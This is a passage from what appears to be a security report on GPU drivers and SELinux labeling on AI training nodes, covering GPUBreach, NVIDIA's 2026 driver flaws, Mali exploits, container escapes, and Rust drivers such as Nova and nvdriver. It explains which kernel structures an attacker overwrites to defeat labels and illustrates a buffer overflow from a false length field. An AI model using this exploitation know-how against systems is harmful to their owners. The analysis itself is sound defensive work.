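The driver flaw that GPUBreach exploited does not depend on the type of memory. GPUBreach used Rowhammer only to take control of the GPU. An attacker who had compromised the GSP firmware (the fourth of the five cases) or a malicious vendor (the fifth) could write a false length directly into the message queue, on an H100 as easily as on an A6000. The IOMMU would permit the write in both cases, because the GSP needs that queue to do its job.

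Lin and colleagues read the driver's code and found dozens of places where it uses data from the GPU without checking it, for example as a copy length, a loop limit or an array index. The buffer in which the GPU reports memory faults has more than a dozen such fields. Some of these are checked in debugging builds, but the compiler leaves those checks out of the version that customers run. The researchers developed only the message-queue flaw into a full takeover, so the other unchecked inputs are not proven attacks.

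Device makers were warned of this kind of attack in 2019, when the Thunderclap project attached a custom-built malicious device to computers and used DMA to exploit flaws in their operating systems, even with the IOMMU on. GPUBreach uses the GPU already inside the machine as the malicious device, so the attacker doesn't need physical access.

NVIDIA probably increased the risk by moving driver work to the GSP. The host driver used to do this work itself and could rely on the values it computed. Some of those values now arrive in messages from the GPU, so the code that reads them needs to treat them as untrusted input.

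Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver copy data from the GPU into private memory, then check every value before using it. The order matters because the GPU could change a value in shared memory after the driver had checked it. They also suggest keeping page tables away from user data in GPU memory, so that a program can't hammer the rows next to them. That would block this use of Rowhammer, but only the input checks would protect the kernel from a GPU compromised in another way.

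### NVIDIA's response

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUBreach on November 11, 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice. They also told Google, which paid them a $600 reward. heise online compared this with the $43,000 Google sometimes pays for serious Chrome flaws and concluded that Google did not consider the danger very high.

NVIDIA issued its August 2026 notice after the GPUThor team contacted the company. According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA recommends using ECC alongside IOMMU isolation but says that ECC alone is not a complete defense. It also recommends data-center products for sites that need more assurance, and advises administrators to watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets and to review who shares each GPU.

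According to the same guidance, a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the attack on the host. "Limit" is more accurate than "block", because GPUBreach and GPUThor's one triple-bit error both led to root access with the IOMMU on.

NVIDIA also says that a driver update alone can't fully fix a hardware problem. This is true of the bit flips, but an update could add the missing checks and so close the route from the GPU into the kernel. No such fix had been publicly announced by early September 2026, when TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reported that GPUThor had neither a patch nor a CVE number, the identifier that public vulnerability lists use. Administrators often scan for CVE numbers to find machines that need updates, and such a scan would miss this problem.

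Without waiting for an announcement, engineers at a site that runs the open kernel modules can read the source of their release to see whether the driver now compares the message length with the size of the buffer. If it doesn't, they can add the check and build the modules themselves, though they would have to repeat the work for each new release and for every other unchecked value they wanted to cover.

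## How often do GPU drivers fail, and what happens to labels when they do?

GPUBreach attacked NVIDIA's driver from the GPU's side by putting a false message into a shared queue. Most of the driver flaws NVIDIA discloses can be exploited without compromising the GPU. A program opens the device files, as any training job does, and sends a request that the driver handles wrongly. In May 2026 NVIDIA fixed 12 flaws in its Linux driver, four of which could give an ordinary user higher privileges. In September it disclosed another 98 across Linux and Windows. On a labeled system, one flaw of the right kind is enough to compromise the labels, because the driver shares its memory with them.

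### Why one write can defeat every label

SELinux keeps everything it needs for a decision in the kernel's own memory. When a process tries to read a file, SELinux takes these steps:

1. It reads a number that stands for the process's label. The number is in the process's credentials, the kernel's record of its identity and rights.
2. It reads the number for the file's label from the kernel's record of the file.
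3. It looks in a cache for an earlier decision about these two labels. If there is none, it works out the answer from the loaded policy.
4. If the policy forbids the access, it reads a flag that shows whether the machine is in enforcing or permissive mode, and refuses only in enforcing mode.

A kernel module can write to nearly all of this data, and an attacker who makes the module write a chosen value to a chosen address can too.

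| What the attacker overwrites | Effect | Trace in SELinux's log |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcing flag | Every process can ignore the labels | SELinux still logs the violations it now allows |
| The label number in a process's credentials | That process gets a different label | Usually none |
| The policy or the cached decisions | Accesses of the attacker's choice become legal | Usually none |
| The code that makes the check | SELinux stops refusing | Depends on the change |

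Changing the credentials is the least noticeable method. If the progress dashboard changes its own label to the training job's, SELinux lets it read the checkpoint because the labels match.

A flaw that only lets a program read kernel memory can expose the checkpoint even if every label stays correct. This is because a 64-bit Linux kernel maps nearly all of main memory into its own address space, including copies of recently read files.

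Linux has some defenses. It loads itself at a random address, so the attacker first has to find the data, and it keeps its code and some of its data read-only. A distributor can also build SELinux without permissive mode, which removes the flag. But process labels have to stay writable, because a process's label changes when it starts a program that runs under another type. Many flaws also allow only a limited write, such as a fixed value just past the end of a buffer. Attackers then have to turn that into a write to any address they choose, which some flaws never allow.

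### Phones on which a GPU flaw switched SELinux off

Android uses SELinux to confine apps, but it lets every ordinary app call the phone's GPU driver. Man Yue Mo, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, showed several times what a flaw in that driver can do. In July 2022 Mo described a mistake in how Arm's Mali driver managed memory. An untrusted app on a Google Pixel 6 could exploit this mistake to read and write kernel memory, become root and disable SELinux.

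In January 2023 Mo published another attack on the same phone. It used a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has released, to let an app run its own code in the kernel. Mo had reported the flaw in July 2022 and Arm released a fix that October, but Google didn't update the Pixel until January. For about three months, anyone could study Arm's fix and work out how to attack phones that didn't have it yet.

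Both apps used only an interface that the policy allowed. SELinux correctly approved their ioctl calls, and the driver then damaged the kernel while handling them.

A third attack, which Mo published in March 2024, worked on a Pixel 8 with memory tagging turned on. When tagging is on, the processor attaches a tag to each block of memory and catches pointers that carry the wrong tag, which stops many use-after-free attacks. It didn't stop this attack because the app reached the memory through the GPU, and the processor doesn't check the GPU's accesses.

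Arm has fixed all three flaws, and NVIDIA's driver is different code. But a training node, like these phones, runs a large GPU driver in the kernel, where it shares memory with SELinux and is accessible to untrusted programs. Arm also reported in 2023 and again in 2024 that attackers might already be exploiting other Mali flaws against real targets.

### NVIDIA's bulletins in 2026

NVIDIA publishes bulletins about fixed driver flaws a few times a year. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) lists 15 flaws from the May 2026 bulletin, 13 in the driver and two in the virtual GPU manager, host software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines. Of the driver flaws, eight affect only Linux, four affect both Linux and Windows, and one affects only Windows. Dell's *DSA-2026-169*, an advisory for the company's own PCs, lists only the five driver flaws that affect Windows.

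The 12 Linux flaws differ in what they would do to a labeled system:

| Worst effect | Flaws | Consequence for labels |
|---|---|---|
| Running code and gaining privileges | 4 | The attacker may be able to change labels or turn off the checks |
| Disclosing memory | 2 | Labels stay correct, but data may leak past them |
| Crashing the system or damaging data | 6 | Labels stay correct, but jobs may fail |

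The most serious of the four is CVE-2026-24187, a use-after-free that the UAE Cyber Security Council lists at 8.8 out of 10 for severity. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* includes Tesla, NVIDIA's older name for its data-center GPUs, among the affected products. Two others involve writing past the end of a buffer.

The remaining vulnerability, CVE-2026-24190, is a missing permission check. According to MITRE, which runs the CVE list, a user could exploit it to gain improper access to GPU resources. Once two jobs have data on a GPU, the driver's checks are often all that separates them, so a gap in those checks could expose one job's data to the other even if the attacker never touches the kernel's memory.

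Less serious flaws matter too. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24197* describes a mistake in the code that manages MIG partitions. The mistake could corrupt data when an administrator rearranges the partitions. A site that uses MIG partitions to keep labels apart relies on that code.

In its next and far longer bulletin, on September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws, 98 of them in the driver (Security NEXT, *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性*, 2026). NVIDIA rated 63 of the driver flaws as high severity and 35 as medium. The errors were mostly of familiar kinds, including out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free, integer overflow and faulty access control. Some were in the driver's kernel layer and some in firmware, so the closed code that NVIDIA moved onto the GPU also has flaws.

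The other 16 were in the virtual-GPU software. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) singles out CVE-2026-47574, a flaw in the Linux virtual GPU manager with a severity score of 9.9. A training node that gives whole GPUs to ordinary processes doesn't run that manager.

Neither report divides the 98 driver flaws between Linux and Windows, so 98 is an upper limit on the number that affect Linux. The proportion in May, when 12 of 13 flaws affected Linux, is a poor guide to the full set. For example, the first two high-severity flaws listed in the UAE Cyber Security Council's summary of NVIDIA's January 2026 bulletin were in the Windows driver.

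### Why the number jumped

The two reports also don't explain the jump from 13 driver flaws to 98. NVIDIA's programmers may have made more mistakes, or people may have searched harder for old ones. NVIDIA may also have saved up fixes or begun to split them into more entries.

The increase extended beyond the driver. The vulnerability tracker stack.watch counted 34 vulnerabilities across all NVIDIA products in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 in 2026 through mid-November. Many of the recent ones are in software for training and serving models. Other companies were also fixing large batches of vulnerabilities. Security NEXT's headlines from around the same date include 108 security fixes in one version of Chrome and 76 in one version of Firefox.

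More searching for flaws, probably with AI tools, would explain this pattern better than a sudden decline in one driver's quality, but this is still a guess. NVIDIA credits outside researchers by CVE number, so those credits could show how many of the 98 flaws outsiders found, but not which tools they used.

If searching explains the increase, most of the 98 flaws were already in the driver in May, when NVIDIA listed 13. An administrator who installed every update that month would still have been running a driver with dozens of serious, unannounced flaws.

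### What a count of CVEs measures

A CVE count is the number of flaws that somebody found, reported and decided to list separately. It doesn't directly measure how many flaws are still in the code. A rising count can even be a good sign, if the company is fixing old flaws faster than it adds new ones.

NVIDIA assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, as GCVE (2025) shows in its entry for an older virtual-GPU flaw. NVIDIA therefore decides whether two related mistakes get one number or two. GCVE scores the quality of NVIDIA's records at 65 out of 100.

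Even simple counts of driver flaws vary between sources. Cybersecurity Help lists 15 flaws for the May bulletin, while TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14. stack.watch has 78 records since 2018 under "GPU Display Driver", fewer than NVIDIA disclosed on a single day in September. It files many driver flaws under product names such as GeForce and Tesla, and warns that its labels may not match.

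Severity ratings also differ between sources. Cybersecurity Help rates every flaw in the May bulletin as low, including the one NVIDIA scores at 8.8. For CVE-2025-33221, a mistake in setting permissions, it lists the attacker as needing only low privileges, while the record at secualive.jp (2026) lists high privileges. None of these scores takes labels into account, so a flaw that leaks a few kilobytes of another process's memory may get a medium score even though, on a labeled system, it breaks the rule the system exists to enforce.

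Some real flaws, like the one GPUThor used, have no CVE number, at least at first. CVE entries can also appear late. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) dates NVIDIA's May bulletin to May 19 and the individual CVE entries to May 26. A scanner that relied on those entries would have missed the flaws for a week after NVIDIA disclosed them.

Administrators can use the bulletins to identify which driver versions to replace and to get a minimum count of driver flaws. The October 2025 and May 2026 bulletins each fixed at least one Linux flaw through which an ordinary user could take over the kernel, so a site running a labeled operating system should expect to install such fixes several times a year.

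### What outside researchers found

The evidence for October 2025 comes from Robin Bastide, a researcher at the French security company Quarkslab. He read the source of NVIDIA's open kernel modules and found two flaws that an unprivileged program could trigger. Together, the flaws let the program read and write kernel memory.

The first flaw is in the unified-memory module. With an unusual kind of allocation, the module follows an invalid pointer, and the kernel kills the thread that made the request. On its own, this flaw can only cause a crash. The second flaw is in the main module, which keeps a list of the threads it is serving. If a thread dies during a request, its entry stays on the list and points to memory that the kernel has released. An attacker who gains control of that memory also controls data that the driver trusts.

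A bulletin lists these as two flaws with separate scores, and a reader could reasonably put off fixing the first. Bastide's attack needed both.

Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025101448* (2025) lists six flaws in the Linux driver from the October 2025 bulletin. According to heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*, NVIDIA fixed them in versions including 580.95.05, and nobody had reported attacks that used them. GPUBreach gained root on a machine running 580.95.05, so installing the October fixes did not protect against that attack.

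Fuzzing is another way to find driver flaws. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. GPU drivers are hard to fuzz because most of their code runs only after a long, correct series of calls, and because each test normally needs a physical GPU. In 2025, Joonkyo Jung and colleagues presented Moneta, which avoids both problems. It records the driver's state while a real program uses a GPU, then starts many copies from that state on machines without one.

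The fuzzer Moneta found ten previously unknown bugs: five in NVIDIA's driver, three in AMD's and two in Arm's Mali driver. These totals are weak evidence of which driver is safest, because Moneta may have reached more of one driver's code than another's. The three AMD bugs do show that outside review of that driver had missed some bugs that automated testing can find.

Fuzzing also misses some errors that matter a great deal for labels. If a missing permission check in the driver lets a program access another user's memory, nothing crashes, so the fuzzer reports no error. To find the bug, someone has to notice that the request should have failed.

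### Flaws outside the kernel

GPU software can also undermine labels without a kernel flaw. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit uses root privileges on the host to place the GPU's device files and libraries inside a container. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found two flaws in the toolkit that let a malicious container image escape its container.

CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, meant an attacker could make the toolkit expose the host's entire file system inside a container. The attacker's program still ran with the container's label, so SELinux in enforcing mode should have refused it access to most host files. Starting the container with label=disable removed that protection. NVIDIA published a fix in September 2024 and issued another in February 2025 because the first was incomplete.

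CVE-2025-23266, from July 2025, affected a part of the toolkit that runs outside the container but accepted settings from the container image. A malicious image could use those settings to make it load the attacker's code. The code ran with the privileges and label of the software that manages containers. SELinux would restrain it very little, because that software needs access to nearly everything on the host. The conclusions about the code's label and SELinux's limited effect follow from how SELinux assigns labels, and Wiz's demonstrations weren't designed to test them.

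The job scheduler is another weak point, because a site that gives each GPU to one label at a time depends on it to keep jobs on the right machines. On November 3, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed several flaws in Slurm, a scheduler that it maintains and that many research clusters use. stack.watch lists one that lets a user reach machines outside the job's allocation and another in a component that runs as root. An Internal job could exploit the first to get onto a server reserved for Restricted work.

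Labels protect better against flaws in the training software itself. In October and November, NVIDIA disclosed that Megatron-LM, its library for training large language models, could run an attacker's code when it loaded a malicious checkpoint. That code would run under the training job's label, so SELinux would still block it from writing to an Internal file. But the job is allowed to call the GPU driver, so the attacker's code could try to exploit any unfixed driver flaw. If that succeeded, the attacker would gain control of the labels through a downloaded file, without needing a user account on the machine.

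### Was Linux already too large?

A skeptic could reply that the GPU driver isn't special, because Linux was already too large to analyze without it and another million lines hardly matter. The Anderson panel thought 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze, and the Linux kernel passed 40 million lines of source in early 2025. Its developers publish thousands of CVEs a year.

Ubuntu's updates give this objection some force. In July 2026, Ubuntu updated the Linux kernel it builds for NVIDIA systems, and OSV's *USN-8508-1* (2026) lists 84 CVEs fixed in that update. Ubuntu's *USN-8508-1* (2026) shows that the flaws were in file systems, networking, storage, cryptography and many other parts of the kernel. A September update to the same kernel, Ubuntu's *USN-8748-1* (2026), again dealt mostly with code unrelated to GPUs.

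Copy Fail, a flaw from 2026, was in a kernel module for cryptography. According to Vulners' *USN-8289-2*, a local attacker could use it to gain higher privileges and possibly escape a container. A program didn't need a GPU to exploit it.

The raw numbers make the problem look worse than it is, however. Since February 2024, Linux developers have assigned their own CVE numbers, and they give one to almost any fix that could conceivably affect security, so Ubuntu's 84 and NVIDIA's 98 measure different things. Much of the kernel never runs on a given machine. For example, Ubuntu's July list includes flaws that can't affect a GPU server because they are in code for the S390, an IBM mainframe processor. The GPU driver makes up a far larger share of the code that a training node loads than of the 40 million lines.

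In 2007, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 received a Common Criteria certificate for meeting requirements derived from the Orange Book's B1 class. A laboratory examined its labeling functions in a fixed configuration, but nobody analyzed every line of code. A site that loads an outside GPU driver loses the assurance that evaluation provided.

Defenders of the original worry argue that access matters more than size, and that every training job must be able to call the GPU driver. An administrator can close many other routes into the kernel. For example, programs reach the module behind Copy Fail through a special kind of socket. SELinux can forbid a container to create one, and few training jobs would be affected. But the administrator can't take the GPU driver away from a training job, or use SELinux to limit the job to a safe subset of the operations inside NVIDIA's main control command. OSG (2026),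 whose members run other people's programs on shared machines, picked out the Linux driver flaws as the most relevant part of NVIDIA's May updates.

This reply is right about the GPU driver but leaves out the kernel code that provides memory, files and processor time. Every program needs that code, which is also large and has flaws. Even without the GPU driver, Linux would be much too big for B3.

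The GPU driver's share of the remaining risk therefore grows as a site restricts other access to the host kernel. On an ordinary container host, a malicious job can choose among hundreds of system calls, and the GPU driver is one target of many. In a sandbox such as gVisor, which handles most system calls itself in an unprivileged process, the job has very little direct contact with the host kernel, but gVisor still has to forward GPU commands to NVIDIA's driver.

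A direct test would count the flaws that a job could reach in one container configuration, with and without the GPU's device files. gVisor's engineers found that the public records seldom contain enough detail for such a count.

Labels can still reduce the number of programs able to attack the driver. The progress dashboard doesn't need a GPU, and if the policy gives its type no access to the device files, it can't send the driver any ioctls. The biology evaluation and the training job still can, so on a node they share, either could reach the other's data through the driver.

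## What changes when the driver's source is open or written in a memory-safe language?

In 2025, Robin Bastide found two flaws in NVIDIA's kernel modules by reading source code that NVIDIA had first published in 2022. Someone planning to attack a training node could have read the same files. Publishing the source lets people outside NVIDIA inspect the module, build and sign their own copy, remove features they don't use and add label checks, but it doesn't protect a system by itself. Even a modified module runs with full kernel privileges, and the GPU's firmware stays closed.

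Writing the driver in a memory-safe language is a separate change from opening its source. Linux now accepts Rust alongside C. The Rust compiler rejects some of the mistakes that let attackers use a driver to attack the kernel, and it adds run-time checks for others. Two projects are writing Rust kernel drivers for NVIDIA GPUs, but as of early December 2026 neither driver is ready for a training cluster.

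### What people have done with the source

Outside inspection has produced results: Bastide's two flaws, which NVIDIA fixed, and the dozens of unchecked inputs that the GPUBreach researchers found.

Attackers gain most from the source just after a fix. They can compare the new release with the previous one, see what NVIDIA corrected and attack machines that still run the old version. With a closed driver they have to compare machine code, which takes more work, but AI has made that easier for capable attackers. *NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100 höher* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that the developer Eric Hartford used AI and reverse engineering to rebuild NVIDIA's 580.178.04 kernel driver in Rust. Evaluators at B1 still need the source, so publishing it is probably a net gain for a site that installs fixes promptly.

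When a driver's source is published, a Linux distributor can compile the whole kernel module from code it has read before signing it. SUSE compiles NVIDIA's open modules and signs them with its own key so that they load under Secure Boot. Signing doesn't require published source, since Canonical has long signed closed NVIDIA modules for Ubuntu. The firmware still has to come from NVIDIA, because the GPU starts only GSP firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. A site that found a flaw in that firmware could not install its own fix.

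A site can also cut features from the module. AMD's driver makes this fairly easy because Linux build options can leave out its display code or its support for older GPUs. NVIDIA's modules need editing by hand. Candidates for removal include the old token method for GPUDirect RDMA and the operations inside NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL that training jobs never use. SELinux can't tell these operations apart, but the driver has to read the operation's number inside the request to carry it out. Checking that number against a list at that point could block unneeded operations before they reach the rest of the module or the firmware.

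Some of the best-known changes to NVIDIA's open kernel modules add features. In 2024, the company tiny corp modified the modules so that GeForce RTX 4090 cards could exchange data directly over PCIe, which NVIDIA's own version doesn't allow. Outsiders can evidently change the modules and still run CUDA. On a labeled system, though, this change would open another path that SELinux doesn't check.

### Label checks inside the driver

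Adding label checks would take more work than removing features. The driver would need to do the following:

1. When a process opens a device file, the driver records the process's SELinux label.
2. When the process allocates GPU memory, the driver attaches the label to its record of that memory.
3. When another process opens a handle to the memory, the driver asks SELinux whether that process may read it, write it or both, and sets up the GPU's page tables to match.
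4. When a network card's driver asks to pin the memory, the driver checks whether data with that label may leave through that card.

These checks would stop the attack in which the progress dashboard creates a GPU buffer and the Trojan horse converter fills it with the checkpoint. The buffer would have the dashboard's label, ⟨Internal, {Weights}⟩. The converter runs at ⟨Restricted, {Weights}⟩, so the driver would let it read the buffer but not write to it.

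Neither NVIDIA's published modules nor AMD's driver checks sensitivity labels this way, though a site may have added its own checks privately. AMD's driver does use the kernel's cgroup code to check whether a program may use a particular GPU. It needs this check because programs reach all of a machine's AMD GPUs for computing through one device file, /dev/kfd, so permissions on that file can't separate one GPU from another. The InfiniBand code in Linux similarly runs an SELinux check when a program sets up a queue pair. A GPU driver could combine the two by running an SELinux check when a program tries to use a particular GPU.

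Such checks would help against malicious programs that use only permitted interfaces, but would do little against a program that exploits a flaw in the driver, because the checks would share memory with the flawed code. They also couldn't stop the timing channels between jobs on one GPU. The site would have to reapply its changes to every new driver release, several times a year, or go without the security fixes.

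### Does moving work into firmware shrink the trusted computing base?

Nova, the Rust driver that kernel developers are writing for NVIDIA GPUs, depends on the GSP, as NVIDIA's open modules do. According to the project's page, Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, this moves much of the complexity from the kernel driver into the firmware. The design also keeps the host's driver software small when the host only manages virtual GPUs for its guests. The developers present this as a gain in stability, since a crash on the host does more damage than one inside a virtual machine.

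The same design can also be defended on security grounds. Code in the host kernel can change labels directly, but code on the GSP can't if the IOMMU confines the GPU. A smaller kernel driver is also easier to analyze. The objection is that the TCB includes firmware by definition, so moving code there doesn't shrink it, and site owners have to trust code that NVIDIA doesn't let them read. An attacker who controls the firmware can also steal the checkpoint's parameters from the GPU without touching the host kernel.

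What the attacker gains depends on where the flaw is and how the site has set its IOMMU:

| Flawed code | IOMMU fully on | IOMMU off or in pass-through mode |
|---|---|---|
| Host driver | Labels and all data on the host and its GPUs | The same |
| GSP firmware | Data on that GPU and in shared buffers, and the host only through a further flaw | Labels and all host memory, plus data on that GPU |

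This assumes that the flaw lets the attacker run code or write wherever the flawed component can.

Moving work to the GSP gives the host's labels some extra protection if the IOMMU is fully on and the driver checks every message from the GPU, which the driver failed to do in GPUBreach. It does not protect the parameters on the GPU. A cluster that runs the IOMMU in pass-through mode runs the closed firmware without isolating the host from it.

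A driver that leaves most of its work to the GSP spends much of its time exchanging messages with it. Rust is good at containing careless mistakes in handling those messages.

### A false length in C and in Rust

Suppose the driver copies each message from the GPU into a buffer of 4,096 bytes, and eight pointers lie just after the buffer in kernel memory. A compromised GPU sends a message with a length field of 4,160. In C, the driver's code might look like this:

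```c
u32 len = msg->length;      /* the GPU wrote this value */
memcpy(buf, msg->data, len);
```

memcpy receives the buffer's address but not its size, so it copies all 4,160 bytes. The last 64 bytes overwrite the eight pointers, and the driver later uses addresses that the attacker chose. One line rejecting lengths above 4,096 would prevent this, but a programmer has to remember to add that check everywhere the driver reads a length.

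A direct translation into safe Rust behaves differently:

```rust
let len = msg.length as usize;
buf[..len].copy_from_slice(&msg.data[..len]);
```

Rust keeps the buffer's size with the buffer. The expression `buf[..len]` refers to the first 4,160 bytes of a 4,096-byte buffer, so a bounds check that the compiler inserted fails before any data moves. The code then panics, which is how Rust stops on an error it cannot handle. Inside the Linux kernel, a panic in Rust code kills the running thread and may bring down the machine. The attacker can still interrupt training but can't overwrite the pointers, so the labels stay intact.

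A more careful programmer would avoid the panic too:

```rust
let dst = buf.get_mut(..len).ok_or(EINVAL)?;
let src = msg.data.get(..len).ok_or(EINVAL)?;
dst.copy_from_slice(src);
```

Here `get_mut` returns `None` if the range doesn't fit, and the function returns an error to its caller. The driver can then discard the message or reset the GPU. Nova's developers have made such changes. In early 2026, while reviewing patches for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, they changed one size calculation to report failure instead of panicking.

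The Rust example assumes the message is already in private memory. If it were still in the shared queue, the GPU could change it while the driver was using it. Rust code for Linux graphics drivers therefore needs special ways to read such memory. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support* mentions one planned for that release, a component for shared system memory with volatile access. "Volatile" tells the compiler not to assume a value stays the same between two reads. The driver should still read the length once and use only that copy.

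Safe Rust leaves several other kinds of error possible:

- **Unsafe blocks.** A driver must use hardware registers, share memory with the device and call kernel functions written in C. The compiler can't verify all of this, so programmers put such code in blocks marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for it. If an unsafe block wrongly declares that the buffer holds 8,192 bytes, the length of 4,160 passes the check and the overflow happens as it did in C.
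- **Logic errors.** The driver might deliver a valid message to the wrong job, or forget to check whether a program may use another program's memory. Every memory access is legal in Rust's terms, so nothing fails.
- **Flaws on the device.** Rust in the host kernel can't correct the GSP firmware, prevent bit flips in GPU memory or stop a DMA transfer to an address that the driver got wrong.

NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin lists four Linux flaws that could give an attacker higher privileges. Safe Rust would have prevented the use-after-free and stopped the two writes past the end of a buffer, but it would not have prevented the missing permission check. Four flaws are too few to reliably estimate the percentage that safe Rust would stop, and some of the affected code might have had to be unsafe even in a Rust driver.

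### Nova in Linux 7.3

Rust GPU drivers can already run demanding programs on other hardware. Asahi Linux, a project that brings Linux to Apple's computers, has shipped one since late 2022. Developers are also writing Tyr, a Rust driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. Ježek's *Ovladač Nvidia Nova s novinkami pro jádro Linux 7.3* covers Tyr's changes for Linux 7.3 along with Nova's.

Nova is for NVIDIA GPUs from the Turing generation onward, and its developers intend it to succeed Nouveau. It has two parts. Nova-core starts the GSP and exchanges commands with it, while nova-drm is meant to provide the standard Linux graphics interface to programs. A host that only manages virtual GPUs could load nova-core and a small virtualization driver, leaving the unneeded nova-drm out of its kernel.

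The nova-core driver was still a stub in March 2025, when Danilo Krummrich posted the fifth revision of its first patches (*Initial Nova Core series*, Krummrich 2025). Krummrich's mid-2026 request to merge new code listed support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and for GA100, the chip in the A100. It also included hardening for the code that handles the VBIOS, the startup firmware and settings stored on the graphics card. The VBIOS is input from the device, like the length field in the example, so this work bears directly on whether a compromised GPU can attack the host.

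Linux 7.3, the newest release, came out on October 18, 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). Linux 7.4 was at its fifth release candidate at the end of November (González, 2026, *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones*). Nova's changes for 7.3 improved how the driver starts the GSP and handles firmware, and continued the work on virtual GPUs and on Hopper and Blackwell. Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova*, expects part of the virtual-GPU support in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6.

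Nova in Linux 7.3 can start recent NVIDIA GPUs, but it can't run a CUDA training job. NVIDIA's CUDA libraries send the company's own ioctl commands to its own device files, and Nova has a different interface. NVIDIA would have to adapt its libraries, or someone would have to write replacements good enough for training. Nova may be useful sooner on hosts that divide GPUs among virtual machines, because those hosts don't need to run CUDA themselves.

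### An independent driver for the Tesla V100

nvdriver, the new Rust driver that Ferreira reported on in December 2026, already runs CUDA. It replaces NVIDIA's main kernel module and accepts the same requests from NVIDIA's libraries. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) lists PyTorch, a common tool for training models, among the software that runs on it. Hartford started the project because he owned a V100, which NVIDIA's open modules don't support.

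The V100 has no GSP, so the kernel module does work that firmware does on newer GPUs. A V100 node running nvdriver may therefore have more of its GPU management in readable code than an H100 node running NVIDIA's open modules. But all of that code has full kernel privileges, and some of it is still in C. Version 0.2, from December 1, moved more of the memory management to Rust. Langner (2026) points out in *nvdriver* that the firmware and the CUDA libraries still come from NVIDIA.

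The project lists GPUs from nine generations, but testing has barely begun on most of them. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?*, based on a reading of the code and bug reports, found that the project had verified only V100s on real hardware, mostly in one server with eight of them. For the other generations, the developers had compared their Rust code with NVIDIA's machine code in a processor emulator. One contributor got CUDA working on an RTX 3090, but the machine froze when one GPU tried to read another's memory directly.

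Hartford wrote nvdriver to remove limits that NVIDIA builds into its software, and some of the driver's features would make a labeled system harder to secure. It permits direct PCIe transfers between GeForce cards, which can bypass the IOMMU if ACS is off. It also runs the V100's memory at 1,107 MHz by default, instead of the normal 877.5 MHz. This raised memory bandwidth by 26.8 percent in the project's tests, but one owner of a PCIe V100 reported hangs and invalid results that went away at the normal speed.

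Sites that still use V100s have a reason to follow the project, because NVIDIA's 580 series is the last to support those cards. Once NVIDIA stops fixing that series, these sites could correct flaws in nvdriver's kernel code themselves, but they would need their own staff to review and maintain the driver. Langner reports that the developer told one user nvdriver wasn't ready to be an everyday replacement, and according to Linuxiac, Hartford is looking for co-maintainers.

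## Can the driver be moved out of the trusted computing base?

A kernel driver written in Rust should have fewer memory errors, but any that remain can still damage the labels, because the driver shares memory with the code that compares them. Running the driver outside the kernel ends that sharing, but a driver in an ordinary process could still program its device to overwrite the kernel by DMA. Something the driver doesn't control therefore has to check the device's memory accesses.

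Since the 1970s, engineers have built several systems that move drivers out of the trusted computing base (TCB), mostly for simpler devices than a GPU. Only passthrough, which gives whole GPUs to virtual machines, both removes the vendor's kernel modules from the host and supports large training jobs today. The GPU's firmware stays in the TCB, and on some servers so does the vendor's software for controlling the links between GPUs.

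### SCOMP's hardware checks

SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, was a commercial Honeywell minicomputer with added hardware called the Security Protection Module. *Secure Communications Processor Specification* (Broadbridge and Mekota, 1976) places this module between the processor, the memory and the devices so that it can check all traffic among them.

Honeywell's SCOMP had four privilege levels, called rings. The kernel ran in ring 0, the most privileged, and users' programs ran in ring 3. On the standard minicomputer, three input and output commands worked only in privileged rings. Honeywell lifted that restriction on SCOMP, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Computer Architectures to Support Systems with Security Requirements* (Landwehr, Tretick and colleagues, 1987). A program in ring 3 could therefore operate a device itself, using driver code from a library in the same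 ring.

To use a device, a program needed a descriptor, a record that the kernel created and the program could not alter:

1. The program asked the kernel for the device. If the label rules allowed it, the kernel added a descriptor for the device to the program's set.
2. The program issued an input or output command.
3. The module looked up the descriptor and checked whether a program in that ring could perform the operation. If not, it stopped the command and alerted the kernel.
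4. The module checked the memory for the transfer against the program's memory descriptors.

Each device descriptor held three ring limits, one each for writing, reading and control operations such as loading microcode (the device's internal program). If the kernel set a tape drive's limits to 3, 3 and 0, a driver in ring 3 could read and write tapes, but only the kernel could replace the drive's microcode.

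The module could handle DMA in two ways. For "premapped" transfers, it checked the whole memory range once and then gave the device real memory addresses. For "mapped" transfers, it gave the device virtual addresses and checked every access. The premapped method needed less checking, but it relied on the device to stay within its range.

Mapped transfers on SCOMP worked much like transfers through a modern IOMMU, and the module, like an IOMMU, did not check sensitivity labels. In Linux, the driver decides which memory to map for a device, without any comparison of labels. On SCOMP, however, a device could use only the memory of the program that started the transfer, and the kernel had already compared labels before giving the program that memory.

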